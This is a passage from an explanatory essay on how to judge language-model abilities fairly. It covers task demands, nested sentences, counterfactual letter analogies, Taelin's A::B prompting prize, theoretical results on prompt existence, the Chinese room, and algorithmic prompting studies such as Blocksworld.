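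Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. For example, image-recognition programs that could only choose from a fixed list of labels gave meaningless patterns seemingly bizarre ones, such as "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. Lampinen's prompt adapts the task to the model, since a few sentences of text are the natural way to tell a language model what it is being asked to do. In another of Firestone's examples, a difference between people and machines remained even though the task gave both the same two possible answers. Nine image-recognition networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same.

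Hu and Frank (2024) applied this approach to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. A task demand is a difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability being measured. For example, presenting sums in a story adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, because the solver must also interpret the story. Using larger numbers makes the test harder without adding a task demand, because the extra difficulty is still arithmetic.

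Hu and Frank tested grammar by asking open models which of two sentences was more grammatical, with "1" or "2" as the answer, and separately by checking which sentence the model gave a higher probability. They tested reasoning by letting models write an answer freely or by comparing the probabilities of a few possible answers. Models did worse on the first, more demanding version of each test, and the gap was larger for models with fewer parameters or less training. A small model's wrong answer to a question about grammar is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the grammar.

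The less demanding version of a test isn't always neutral, though. A list of possible answers contains the right one, so it narrows the search like a hint. Comparing probabilities raises a different problem, because people can't be measured this way. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes a dispute over this method. Researchers who asked versions of GPT-3 directly whether sentences were grammatical found low accuracy. Others paired each sentence from the same material with a near-identical one that differed in grammaticality, and compared probabilities. Models then did almost perfectly on most kinds of sentence. The critics replied that grammaticality is an absolute judgment, and that a preference between two sentences is not comparable to people's judgments of single sentences.

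Nested sentences were the exception to those good results, and people were near chance on them too. Lakretz and colleagues had also compared probabilities, so GPT-2 failed on the less demanding kind of test. Lampinen's examples must therefore have done something other than make it easier to answer. They may have shown the model what sort of text to expect, or given it practice.

### Whether more time helps

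The 2025 paper on linguistic cognition questions whether the distinction applies to current language models at all. People do better on nested sentences when they have more time or can use pencil and paper, which suggests that they know the grammar but lack the memory. The paper argues that there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change how a model handles such sentences.

Reasoning models offer a way to check this, since they do take more time. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses and asked who did what in each. Half were plausible, like "The cat that the dog chased meowed." The others had the same structure but were implausible, like "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." A model that relies on what usually happens should have trouble with the implausible sentences.

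Without their reasoning modes, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered about 80% of questions about sentences with one nested clause, and between 24% and 52% for sentences with six. Plausibility made little difference with one or two nested clauses. With three or more, the models did better on plausible sentences, and with six the average gap was over nine percentage points. So they seem to have relied more on meaning as the structure became harder to follow.

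Reasoning improved accuracy, which is evidence that more time helps. But in their written steps, models still sometimes chose a plausible reading over the one the grammar required, or refused to report an implausible event. Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 volunteers on eight sentences. Unlike the Italian participants, each volunteer saw only one sentence, to prevent practice. Plausibility helped people at some levels and hurt them at others. With only three people per sentence, the results can't establish whether people or models are better.

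Newer evidence also favors the models. Lappin cites a 2025 paper by Oh and Linzen, who argue that current models surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have near-perfect access to all the preceding text. If they are right, people struggle with nested sentences mainly because of limited memory, which affects models much less.

People can excuse any failure by claiming that the competence is there but hidden, just as they can by claiming that a better prompt would have worked. Anyone who claims hidden competence should name the obstacle that supposedly hides it, remove only that obstacle, and see whether the failure disappears. A dispute about letter puzzles came close to meeting this standard.

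### Rearranged alphabets

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave letter puzzles to GPT-3 and to students at the University of California, Los Angeles. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moved one place forward in the alphabet. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of puzzle, without training on the task or seeing solved examples. Webb and colleagues therefore concluded that models like GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems.

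Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that such puzzles appear on the web and might have been in GPT-3's training data. They invented an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e. If b f z t changes to b f z n, then p d i c should change to p d i s. They also made some letters move two places rather than one. With both changes, GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 students at the University of Washington still did well.

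GPT-3 did much better on the remaining two types, removing a repeated letter and putting letters in order. Hodel and West noted that neither requires finding a letter that isn't already in the puzzle.

The comparison had the same weakness as the one with nested sentences. The students saw an extra example that introduced the new alphabet, while GPT-3 got one line telling it to use that alphabet. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tried three prompts. One was close to the instructions for their human participants and included a solved example with an explanation of its answer. All three GPT models did best with Hodel and West's single line. Lampinen's remedy of giving the model roughly what the people got therefore did not close the gap here.

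Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. Across all versions of the simplest puzzles, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-3.5 35% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. On the hardest puzzles, which combined three further changes such as doubled letters and reversed order, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%.

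The models seemed to understand the new alphabets. GPT-4 was always right when Lewis and Mitchell asked it for the next letter in one, and at least 97% of the time when they asked for the previous letter. It had the information needed for the simplest puzzles but often failed to use it.

### Counting with code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that language models do poorly on puzzles in a shuffled alphabet because solving them requires working out the position of each letter, and the models count badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs, and it did about as well as people on Hodel and West's alphabet. Ordinary GPT-4 got only 21.7% right.

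Several checks support their explanation. When they told the version of GPT-4 that could run code not to do so, its score fell to 22.5%, so the improvement didn't come from another difference between the two versions. Ordinary GPT-4 correctly stated the distance between two nearby letters only 10.8% of the time. Letting it reason in words before answering helped somewhat, but it still did worse than both people and GPT-4 with code.

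The test wasn't perfectly even. In the 2024 preprint by Webb, Holyoak and Lu, ordinary GPT-4 answered 600 puzzles, while the version that could run code answered only 120. When the version with code declined to answer because the pattern was too uncertain, the researchers reran it until it answered. But they never told it to write code or mentioned the positions of letters.

Who wrote the procedure matters for judging who solved the problem. Claude counted letters by following a procedure that Anthropic's staff wrote, whereas here GPT-4 wrote the procedure and a computer carried it out. The researchers supplied a tool that can do almost anything, and GPT-4 decided how to use it.

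Lewis and Mitchell disagreed that the puzzles require counting. A person can see that n follows t in the new alphabet without working out that t is the ninth letter and n the tenth. The puzzles were meant to test whether a solver can apply an abstract idea such as "the next one" in an unfamiliar setting. Translating b f z t into 6 7 8 9 makes the setting familiar again. Webb and colleagues accepted this description but considered the translation a point in the model's favor, because people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones.

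Both positions are reasonable, because the two sides want to measure different things. Running code is legitimate if the test is whether the system can solve new puzzles by any means it chooses, but the code does part of the task if the test is whether the language model can use an unfamiliar order directly. Webb and colleagues report that GPT-4 used code only to look up positions, while Lewis and Mitchell describe programs that also calculated the differences between positions and built the answer.

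A numbered alphabet in the prompt would better distinguish these possibilities. The model would no longer need to count, but it would still have to find the rule and apply it without a program. If counting were the only obstacle, GPT-4 should then do about as well as people.

There is already some evidence that counting was not the only obstacle. Lewis and Mitchell note that code helped less with repairing a sequence or putting letters in order. A program given every letter's position can easily sort five letters, so at least some of the remaining errors probably came from failing to identify the change shown in the example.

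Lewis and Mitchell also tested grids of digits, which don't involve a shuffled alphabet. In the original version by Webb and colleagues, the solver works out the pattern and fills in the last cell. de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated that experiment with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed the original effects. Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell to a random place in the grid. People's accuracy rose from 72% to 77%, while GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%. GPT-4 had correctly located the empty cell in all nine positions of a sample grid, so it hadn't just misread the layout.

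## Any prompt allowed: the A::B prize of 2024

Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 a tool for their letter puzzles but never told it how to use the tool. In a contest in April 2024, contestants could write anything they liked in the prompt, including how to solve the task, as long as the model worked out the answer without running code.

The programmer Victor Taelin started the argument with a Twitter post announcing "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve". By GPTs he meant models built on the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all language models. He wrote that most children could learn the puzzle and solve it in a minute, but that every existing model failed. He took this as proof that such models can't reason at all outside their training data. The page of a prediction market, *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, preserves the post.

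### The puzzle

The puzzle, called A::B, has four symbols: A#, #A, B# and #B. (Taelin calls them tokens, but they aren't the tokens that a language model reads.) An instance is a row of these symbols. Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, gives four rules for rewriting neighbors:

- A# #A vanishes.
- B# #B vanishes.
- A# #B becomes #B A#.
- B# #A becomes #A B#.

Two neighbors therefore react only when their # signs face each other. If the letters match, both symbols disappear, and if the letters differ, the symbols trade places. The solver continues until no # signs face each other. The instance in Taelin's original post had seven symbols and takes seven steps:

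| Row | Next step |
| --- | --- |
| A# B# B# #A B# #A #B | The third and fourth symbols trade places |
| A# B# #A B# B# #A #B | The second and third trade places |
| A# #A B# B# B# #A #B | A# #A vanishes |
| B# B# B# #A #B | The third and fourth trade places |
| B# B# #A B# #B | B# #B vanishes |
| B# B# #A | The second and third trade places |
| B# #A B# | The first and second trade places |
| #A B# B# | Finished |

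The order of the steps doesn't affect the answer. Each symbol has only one # sign, so two pairs that are ready to be rewritten never share a symbol and can't interfere with each other.

The number of steps also has a limit. A symbol with its # on the right can react at most once with each symbol to its right that has its # on the left. With 12 symbols there are at most 6 × 6 = 36 such pairs, and six A#'s followed by six #B's take all 36 steps. With 20 symbols the limit is 10 × 10 = 100. Most instances take far fewer steps. Taelin's *A::B Prompting Challenge* gives an average of six for 12 symbols.

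The problem has a shortcut that isn't stated in the rules. It treats A# and #A as opening and closing brackets, and B# and #B as a second kind of bracket. It matches each kind separately, ignoring the other, and deletes every matched pair. The answer is the remaining symbols that begin with #, in their original order, followed by the remaining ones that end with it. In the instance above, the first A# matches the first #A and the last B# matches #B, which leaves #A B# B#.

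### The terms and the win

Some people soon got models to solve the seven-symbol instance. Taelin replied that he had meant it only as an example, but admitted that his original statement was "absolutely wrong", since GPTs could obviously solve instances of that length. He then offered $10,000 for a prompt that worked on random instances of 12 symbols.

The prompt could be up to 8,000 tokens long and include papers, code, any number of worked examples, or threats. Contestants could choose any public transformer model, but they couldn't train it on the puzzle, connect it to the internet or let it run code. The model had to answer in a single response of up to 32,000 tokens. To win, a prompt had to produce 45 correct answers out of 50. Under a later rule, contestants had to post a cryptographic fingerprint of their prompt before the deadline and reveal the text afterwards, so nobody could change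 an entry after seeing others.

Taelin also wrote in advance that a win wouldn't mean GPTs could solve the problem in general. He had chosen 12 symbols to make a solution possible, and he wasn't confident that nobody would succeed. But he predicted that no GPT would ever manage 20 symbols without running code.

The first entries were correct about 10% of the time, according to the newsletter *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, but within 48 hours contestants had passed 90%. The winner, who went by Bob and posted as @futuristfrog, used Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model. Taelin reported on Twitter that Bob's prompt got 47 of 50 right, and conceded that his original claim had been wrong.

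Bob had written his prompt specifically for A::B. One trader in the GPT-5 prediction market called the solution "comically long and verbose" for such a problem, and stressed how much it differed from a plain statement of the rules. A second contest offered $2,500 for the cheapest prompt that worked. The winning entry used an average of about 9,000 input tokens per instance, and Claude wrote about 1,270 tokens in reply. The contestant who submitted it said it was essentially someone else's work.

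### What random instances rule out

A seven-symbol puzzle has 4⁷ = 16,384 possible instances. Taelin remarked that a prompt could include the answers to all of them, but that would take a prompt longer than the 8,000-token limit. With 12 symbols, there are 4¹² = 16,777,216 instances. Even at one token per answer, 8,000 tokens would cover fewer than one instance in 2,000, and covering 90% would take about 15 million answers. Bob's prompt therefore had to contain or bring out something that applies to instances its author had never seen, rather than work by listing answers.

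Choosing instances at random also guards against picking an easy one by luck. One contestant reported that GPT-4 had solved a row that began with nine symbols such as #B and #A and ended with three B#'s. No # signs faced each other, so the row was already finished and the model only had to copy it. Random selection produces such a row about once in 315 tries. When the contestant tried a harder instance, ChatGPT appeared to have run code, which the rules prohibited.

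The sample of 50 was large enough to be informative, because a prompt that is right 80% of the time would get at least 45 right in only about 5% of attempts. In the second contest, prompts had to solve only 10 of 12 instances, and a prompt with the same 80% success rate would pass more than half the time if all 12 were equally hard for it.

However, people could enter as often as they liked. If 20 prompts were each right 80% of the time, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would reach 45 by luck. Bob's 47 is more convincing, because a single such prompt would reach it less than 1% of the time.

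### What the contestants supplied

A model may score well on random instances because the contestant supplied the procedure. In this puzzle, though, Taelin's description had already supplied one: find two # signs that face each other, apply the matching rule, and repeat. A solver who does this without mistakes always gets the right answer, so models that failed when given the rules mostly failed to carry out the steps correctly. The contestants' main contribution was finding out how to make a model do this reliably.

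One entry for GPT-4 did this by replacing the puzzle's symbols with others, and it got 11 of 12 right. A trader in the prediction market tried something similar with the letters A, B, C and D and a few extra instructions, and GPT-4 made only one mistake on the original instance. These are single attempts, but they suggest that the # signs were part of the difficulty. If so, the # signs were a task demand in Hu and Frank's sense, since reading them has little to do with the ability to follow rules.

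Other failures also had little to do with the rules. One contestant's prompt got 8 of 12 right, and in three of the four failures the model reached its limit of 4,096 output tokens before it finished.

Some models made mistakes even with a good description of the procedure. One commenter wrote a prompt as a short program with an example of its output, and asked the model to continue as if it were running the program. Given this prompt, two Mixtral models often wrongly rewrote pairs such as A# A#, whose # signs don't face each other. The commenter spent only ten minutes on the prompt, so a better one might have helped.

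Claude 3 Opus had also repeatedly failed with other prompts. Reshetnikov (2024) posted the model's explanation, which listed mistakes in identifying the pairs and a failure to notice errors as causes. The proposed remedies were more worked examples and a check that the number of symbols never changes from odd to even or from even to odd. The check is valid because every step removes either two symbols or none. But a model's account of its own mistakes is weak evidence of their cause, and this one also included the possibility that the puzzle exposes inherent limitations of the architecture.

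The prize therefore provides good evidence about whether a model can carry out a method it has been given, but very little about whether it can find a method itself. Researchers could test this by giving a model only the rules and checking whether it discovers the bracket shortcut.

Taelin cared about new methods too. When someone suggested that a GPT could use Wolfram Alpha, a program that answers mathematical questions, Taelin called it a collection of solutions designed by people. Connecting a GPT to it wouldn't make the GPT able to solve new problems. The same objection applies to a prompt that includes a procedure.

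Taelin's best example of human reliability was the Mathematical Tables Project, an American program that began in the 1930s and employed people to calculate by hand. He wrote that they multiplied 20-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy. They followed worksheets that the project's mathematicians had prepared, so their accuracy is evidence that people can carry out long calculations, as Taelin argued, but not that they could have designed the worksheets.

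### What it means that a prompt exists

Three theoretical and experimental results help to clarify how much anyone can infer from the existence of a successful prompt.

Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2024) that a single transformer of fixed size can compute every computable function, given the right prompt. A computable function is one that a computer program could calculate with unlimited time and memory. The prompt encodes a program for a simple abstract machine, and the transformer simulates the machine step by step in its chain of thought. So ∀t ∃p S(p, t) is true for this transformer when t ranges over computable tasks.

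This counts against part of Taelin's position. He had written that specific limitations of the architecture make the puzzle intractable at any scale. A::B is computable, so at least one transformer can solve instances of any length if it has enough room to write. But the theorem also shows that the existence of a prompt may reveal little. If every computable task has a prompt that works, then finding one for A::B doesn't distinguish it from the other tasks. Someone still has to write the prompt, just as someone has to write the program that a new laptop runs to calculate taxes.

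The theorem doesn't prove that Claude 3 Opus, or any other trained model, is universal in this way. Qiu and colleagues designed their transformer's parameters for the purpose, and its calculations need more numerical precision as the task gets longer. For a trained model, it is an open question whether a given prompt will work, so a success like Bob's does show that Opus can follow that prompt.

Aman Bhargava and colleagues (2023) studied trained models in *What's the Magic Word?*. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten extra tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most probable continuation. They succeeded at least 97% of the time for the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that were originally most probable. Short prompts could sometimes make even the least probable token the most probable.

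If someone knows the right answer and searches for a prompt that produces it, success is weak evidence that the model could have found the answer. A string of odd words could also steer a model toward an answer without containing anything a person would recognize as a hint, which weakens one contrast with Clever Hans, that anyone can check the cues in a prompt. However, Bhargava and colleagues searched for a new prompt for each passage and controlled only one token. The A::B rules excluded this method by requiring a single prompt for instances its author hadn't seen.

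The third result concerns prompts that people improve by trial and error. Victor Akinwande and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Prompt Engineering May Not Require Rethinking Generalization*, asked why such prompts usually still work on new data. They studied models that classify images by comparing them with short texts. Part of the answer is that there are relatively few short prompts, so it is hard to find one that fits a large set of examples by accident. A simple version of the mathematics is:

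E ≤ Ê + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

E is the prompt's error rate on new instances, and Ê is its error rate on the m instances that its author used to improve it. P is the probability that a language model chosen in advance assigns to the prompt's text. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A longer or stranger prompt has a smaller P, which weakens the guarantee.

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, all equally probable. If someone adjusts a 20-token prompt on 10,000 instances, its error rate on new instances will be at most about 10.5 percentage points higher than on those 10,000, with 95% confidence. For an 8,000-token prompt, the same guarantee would require about four million instances. Akinwande and colleagues got much tighter limits by using a real language model for P, because it makes ordinary English far more probable than random tokens. On ImageNet, a large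 collection of labeled photographs, their limits were often within a few percentage points of the true error rate.

A guarantee of this kind supports the claim that a prompt will work on more instances of the same task. It does not extend to other tasks, or even to A::B with 20 symbols if all the examples had 12. It also does not distinguish elicitation from supplying the solution, since a correct procedure is often short and works on new instances because it is correct. Testing on fresh instances, as Taelin did, also takes much less work. With 50 of them, there is no need to count prompts unless many people submit one.

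### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, introduced in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), addresses the older question of whether following a procedure correctly is enough for understanding. Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book, written in English, that refers to Chinese symbols only by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers. The rules are so good that the people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know what the questions or answers mean. Searle concluded that running a program can't be sufficient for understanding, because he runs the program without understanding the Chinese.

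The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the symbols and the paper he uses for notes. The whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a brain can understand Chinese even though no single neuron does.

Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, outdoors. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say this begs the question. If memorizing the rules created a second system of thought in his head, that system might understand Chinese without his knowing. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

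Searle's argument is about whether following a rule book amounts to understanding, while the dispute over prompts is mostly about who wrote the rule book. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. If Searle had worked out the rules himself by studying which symbols tend to follow which, his argument would still apply, because he would still know only the shapes. But we could reasonably expect him to work out rules for another unfamiliar script. Conversely, an experienced accountant who follows someone else's worksheet may understand every line of it and still have been unable to devise it.

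A::B separates the two questions especially well because its symbols don't refer to anything, so there is little to understand beyond the rules. Someone could agree with Searle about Chinese and still accept that Claude 3 Opus solved A::B in the same sense as anyone else who solves it.

The systems reply does help with one point in the dispute. Bob's prompt and Claude 3 Opus together formed a system that could reliably solve 12-symbol instances and won the prize. Someone who gives Opus a different puzzle without Bob's prompt is using another system, so the first system's success is a poor guide to what the second will do, whether or not either understands anything.

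### Longer instances with only the rules

The creator of the GPT-5 prediction market proposed the natural next test, with longer instances and no engineered prompt. GPT-5 would get the text of Taelin's original post, which included the rules and one solved example, followed by a new instance of at least 20 symbols. It couldn't use code or other tools. One trader thought this would be much harder than what Opus had done with a specialized prompt. Before GPT-5 came out, the market probability of success was 79%.

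Few scores have been published for this exact test. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a collection of more than 100 automatically generated tasks used to test and train models. One task, "ab", is Taelin's puzzle, with a length of 10 on the easy setting and 25 on the hard one. A row of 25 symbols can take up to 156 steps, so even a small error rate per step can lead to a much higher error rate for the whole puzzle.

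On the hard settings of all the tasks, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 63.5% and 59.5% accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which weren't reasoning models, averaged 41.5% and 40.3%. On algorithmic tasks, the two reasoning models scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower on the hard settings than on the easy ones. These averages cover many kinds of problems, so they can't settle Taelin's prediction about 20 symbols, but they suggest that training a model to reason at length helps it with problems for which nobody has written a special prompt.

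Such a test is also becoming harder to interpret. Stojanovski and colleagues published their task generators, and their example training setup includes "ab". A newer model that solves 25-symbol instances from the rules alone may have trained on thousands of others, as recent models apparently did with "strawberry".

The practice may still help with other problems. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on algorithmic tasks and tested it on kinds of problems it hadn't been trained on. Its score rose from 24% to 53% in algebra and from 1% to 23% in geometry. People had designed the training tasks and the program that checked the answers, but nobody had given the model a procedure for algebra or geometry.

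## Prompts of graded generality: stacking blocks

Every row in the A::B contest had 12 symbols, so the results couldn't show whether the winning prompt would have worked on longer rows. Several researchers have claimed that a prompt can teach a model a procedure that works at any length by giving a few examples with every step written out. A team at Arizona State University tested this claim in 2024 with a puzzle about toy blocks. They tried problems longer than those in the examples, and they also tried prompts that showed a more general procedure than the problems needed.

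### Examples with the steps written out

The claim grew out of work on chains of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added written intermediate steps to the worked examples in a prompt. An example about tennis balls included the sum 5 + 6 = 11 as well as the answer. Adding these steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Wei and colleagues concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, which is close to Branwen's argument about GPT-3.

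Wei and colleagues also checked whether the steps carried over to longer problems. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The names in the examples all had two words. The largest PaLM model solved nearly all new two-word names, but did worse on names with three or four words. When the examples didn't show the steps, it failed on the longer names. They acknowledged that their examples contained the whole structure of the solution, so the model only had to repeat the steps with new letters.

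### Addition from 5 digits to 19

*Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) tested much longer problems. Zhou and colleagues suspected that models often draw the wrong rule from examples because the examples are ambiguous. In 128 + 367, the rightmost digits produce a carry and the next pair doesn't. Someone who had never learned to add might conclude either that any sum above 9 produces a carry or that only the rightmost pair does.

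Their remedy, algorithmic prompting, was to write out each step in enough detail to rule out the wrong readings. At each step, the prompt lists the digits still to be added, takes the last digit of each number, and calculates:

- s = a + b + c
- next digit of the answer = s mod 10 (the remainder when s is divided by 10)
- new carry = (s − s mod 10) / 10

Here a and b are the two digits, and c is the carry from the previous step. For 8 and 7 with no carry, s is 15, the next digit is 5 and the new carry is (15 − 5) / 10 = 1. The prompt then lists the remaining digits again, so the model can always take the last item in a list rather than having to find, say, the eleventh digit of a long number.

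Zhou and colleagues gave three such examples, with answers of up to five digits, to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. They tested it on 2,000 sums with answers of up to 19 digits, beyond which the text began to exceed the model's length limit. At 19 digits, Codex got 90.5% right. With the same three sums and their answers but no steps, it got 9.5% right. Written instructions for adding, with no worked examples, also became less effective as the numbers grew.

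The method also worked for parity, a task on which GPT-3 stayed at 50:50 no matter how many examples Branwen gave it. When the prompt spelled out the steps, Codex was right 95% of the time on lists of 20 ones and zeros. Branwen was right that failure with one prompt doesn't rule out success with another, but this prompt worked because it included the procedure.

Two checks suggest that Codex was following the steps. Whenever its final answer to a sum was correct, so were all the intermediate steps. Zhou and colleagues also put false sums in the examples, such as 8 + 6 + 0 = 15. Accuracy fell only slightly when a minority of the steps were false, but fell to nearly zero when all of them were. Random labels had reduced accuracy far less in the classification tests. If Codex had used the examples only as a reminder to add the way it already knew, the false sums should have had little effect.

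But Codex also relied on what it had learned in training. When the researchers reduced the prompt mostly to symbols, accuracy fell a little. It fell much further when they replaced the keywords "Len" and "Max" (for length and maximum) with the misleading "Str" and "Min", even though the steps stayed the same.

Zhou and Sedghi (2023) wrote in a later article for Google, *Teaching language models to reason algorithmically*, that the results show the model "executing an input-agnostic algorithm", meaning one that works the same way whatever the numbers are. They describe the method both as teaching models an algorithm and as extracting abilities from them, and the experiment doesn't settle which description is better. It shows that Codex could execute a procedure on problems almost four times as long as the examples, but people had written the procedure.

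Codex added every pair of digits correctly. Its most common remaining mistake was miscopying the list of digits still to be added, and most errors came in the early steps, when the lists were longest. A model can therefore follow a procedure and still fail on long problems because it copies information incorrectly.

### Five prompts for one puzzle

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubted that models learn general procedures from examples. They used Blocksworld, a classic test for planning programs, in which lettered blocks stand on a table or on one another. A hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Each problem gives a starting arrangement and a goal, and the answer is a plan, such as "pick up B, stack B on A". A program checks that every move is legal and that the plan reaches the goal.

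One simple procedure solves every Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. Its plans are never more than twice as long as the shortest possible plan.

Much of the study used easier table-to-stack problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver only has to find the bottom block and then add the others in order. A stack of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) moves, since the solver has to pick up and place each block except the bottom one.

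The researchers wrote five prompts, from the most general to the most specific.

| Prompt | Help it gives | Problems it should cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Let's think step by step" | A nudge | Any problem |
| Progression proof | For each move in an example, the arrangement before it, why the rules allow it, and the arrangement after it | Any planning problem written in the same formal language |
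| Universal algorithm | Take everything apart, then rebuild | Any Blocksworld problem |
| Stacking prompt | Find the bottom block, then add the rest | Table-to-stack problems |
| Alphabetical stacking | Add the next letter in the sequence | Table-to-stack problems with the goal in alphabetical order |

Unlike the three prompts below it, the progression proof shows how to check that each move is legal but not how to choose the next one. A model's failure with it is weak evidence about whether models can learn a procedure from a prompt, because this prompt doesn't contain a complete one.

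### The results on 261 stacks

The researchers tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 261 table-to-stack problems, with stacks of up to 20 blocks. The stacking prompt contained two examples, one with two blocks and one with three.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help beyond the rules | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 10.3% |
| General Blocksworld examples, no steps | 6.1% | 16.4% |
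| Progression proof | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3% | 37.1% |
| Table-to-stack examples, no steps | 8.8% | 15.7% |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3% | 24.5% |

The stacking prompt raised GPT-4's score from 3.8% to 59.3%. But accuracy dropped as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, and only the prompt for alphabetical stacking still worked with more than a handful of blocks. GPT-4 solved all of a separate set of 17 problems with that prompt, compared with one when the examples had no steps. Claude also solved all 17, but it had already solved 16 without the steps.

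Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns between the examples and the problem and had not learned the procedure. Someone who has learned how to build a stack can build a taller one in the same way, and can use a general method on an easy problem by ignoring the parts they don't need. The researchers wrote that no broader prompt improved performance nearly as much as the stacking prompt.

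The paper's table contradicts this last point. GPT-4 solved 51.3% of the problems with the universal algorithm, only 21 fewer problems than with the stacking prompt. Claude did better with the universal algorithm, solving 97 problems instead of 64. GPT-4 Turbo did almost equally well with both, at 37.1% and 40.6%. The universal prompt's examples start with blocks in stacks and include many lines on taking them apart, which a table-to-stack problem doesn't require. The models often succeeded anyway, so they can't have needed examples that closely matched the problem.

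The impression that only narrow prompts work comes partly from tests of each prompt on the full range of problems it was meant to cover. On 270 problems from all of Blocksworld, the universal algorithm raised GPT-4's score from 7.4% to 28.8%, and Claude's from 11.4% to 17.7%. These scores are much lower than GPT-4's 59.3% on table-to-stack problems, but the problems are also harder, because the solver may have to take stacks apart first. Since both the prompt and the problems changed, we can't tell from these scores which made the difference. When the prompts were tested on the same 261 problems, the broader one did only a little worse with GPT-4 and better with Claude.

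The drop on taller stacks is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, but a model that had learned the procedure and sometimes made mistakes would also do worse on taller stacks. If it places each block correctly with probability p, it builds a stack of n blocks correctly with probability pⁿ⁻¹. With p = 0.95, it would succeed on 90% of stacks of three and 38% of stacks of 20. Its average over all heights from 3 to 20 would be about 60%, close to GPT-4's score.

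This calculation shows only that GPT-4's overall score is compatible with slips at a steady rate. To tell slips from a failure to learn, researchers would need to find the first wrong move in each plan and check whether the rate of mistakes per block rises once stacks are taller than those in the examples.

Stechly and colleagues also sampled five answers to each problem and chose the most frequent plan, which can correct random slips. With the stacking prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 40.6% to 24.5%, while Claude's rose slightly, from 24.5% to 26.4%. For most problems, all five plans were different, so the final choice was random. This variety suggests that the models weren't consistently applying one wrong rule, but it also shows that they were far from applying the right one reliably.

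Codex had done much better at long addition, possibly because of how Zhou and colleagues wrote their prompt. After each step, their examples list what remains to be done. The stacking prompt doesn't, so the model has to search the original goal again to find the next block, which takes longer for a taller stack. The progression proof restates the arrangement after each move but doesn't explain how to choose a move. None of the five prompts combines a complete procedure with a running list of what remains, so the study didn't test the closest Blocksworld equivalent of algorithmic prompting.

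### Coins, letters and long sums

Stechly and colleagues also extended two tasks from Wei and colleagues and added one of their own. In the first, a coin starts heads up, several people each flip it or leave it alone, and the task is to say whether it is still heads up. This is parity again, since only an odd number of flips changes the answer. The examples had at most three people, while the main test had up to 28 and an extended test had up to 75. Accuracy fell more noticeably only beyond about 30 people. A few short examples were enough for problems roughly ten times as long, which doesn't fit well with the paper's general conclusion.

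The researchers also used examples with incorrect chains of thought on the coin and last-letter tasks, and the model did nearly as well as with correct ones. This result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how they made the chains incorrect. A false conclusion after sound steps might do less harm than a mistake in every step. In two examples in the appendix's sample coin-flip prompt, the steps conclude "no" but the final answer is "yes", although the prompt's title doesn't label it as incorrect.

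False steps had nearly eliminated Codex's success at addition. The results may differ because the models already knew how to track a coin or pick out last letters, and needed only a reminder to write down the steps. Codex couldn't add long numbers reliably without the procedure, so it depended on the steps being right. If so, the examples elicited an existing ability in the coin and last-letter tasks, but supplied a missing procedure for addition.

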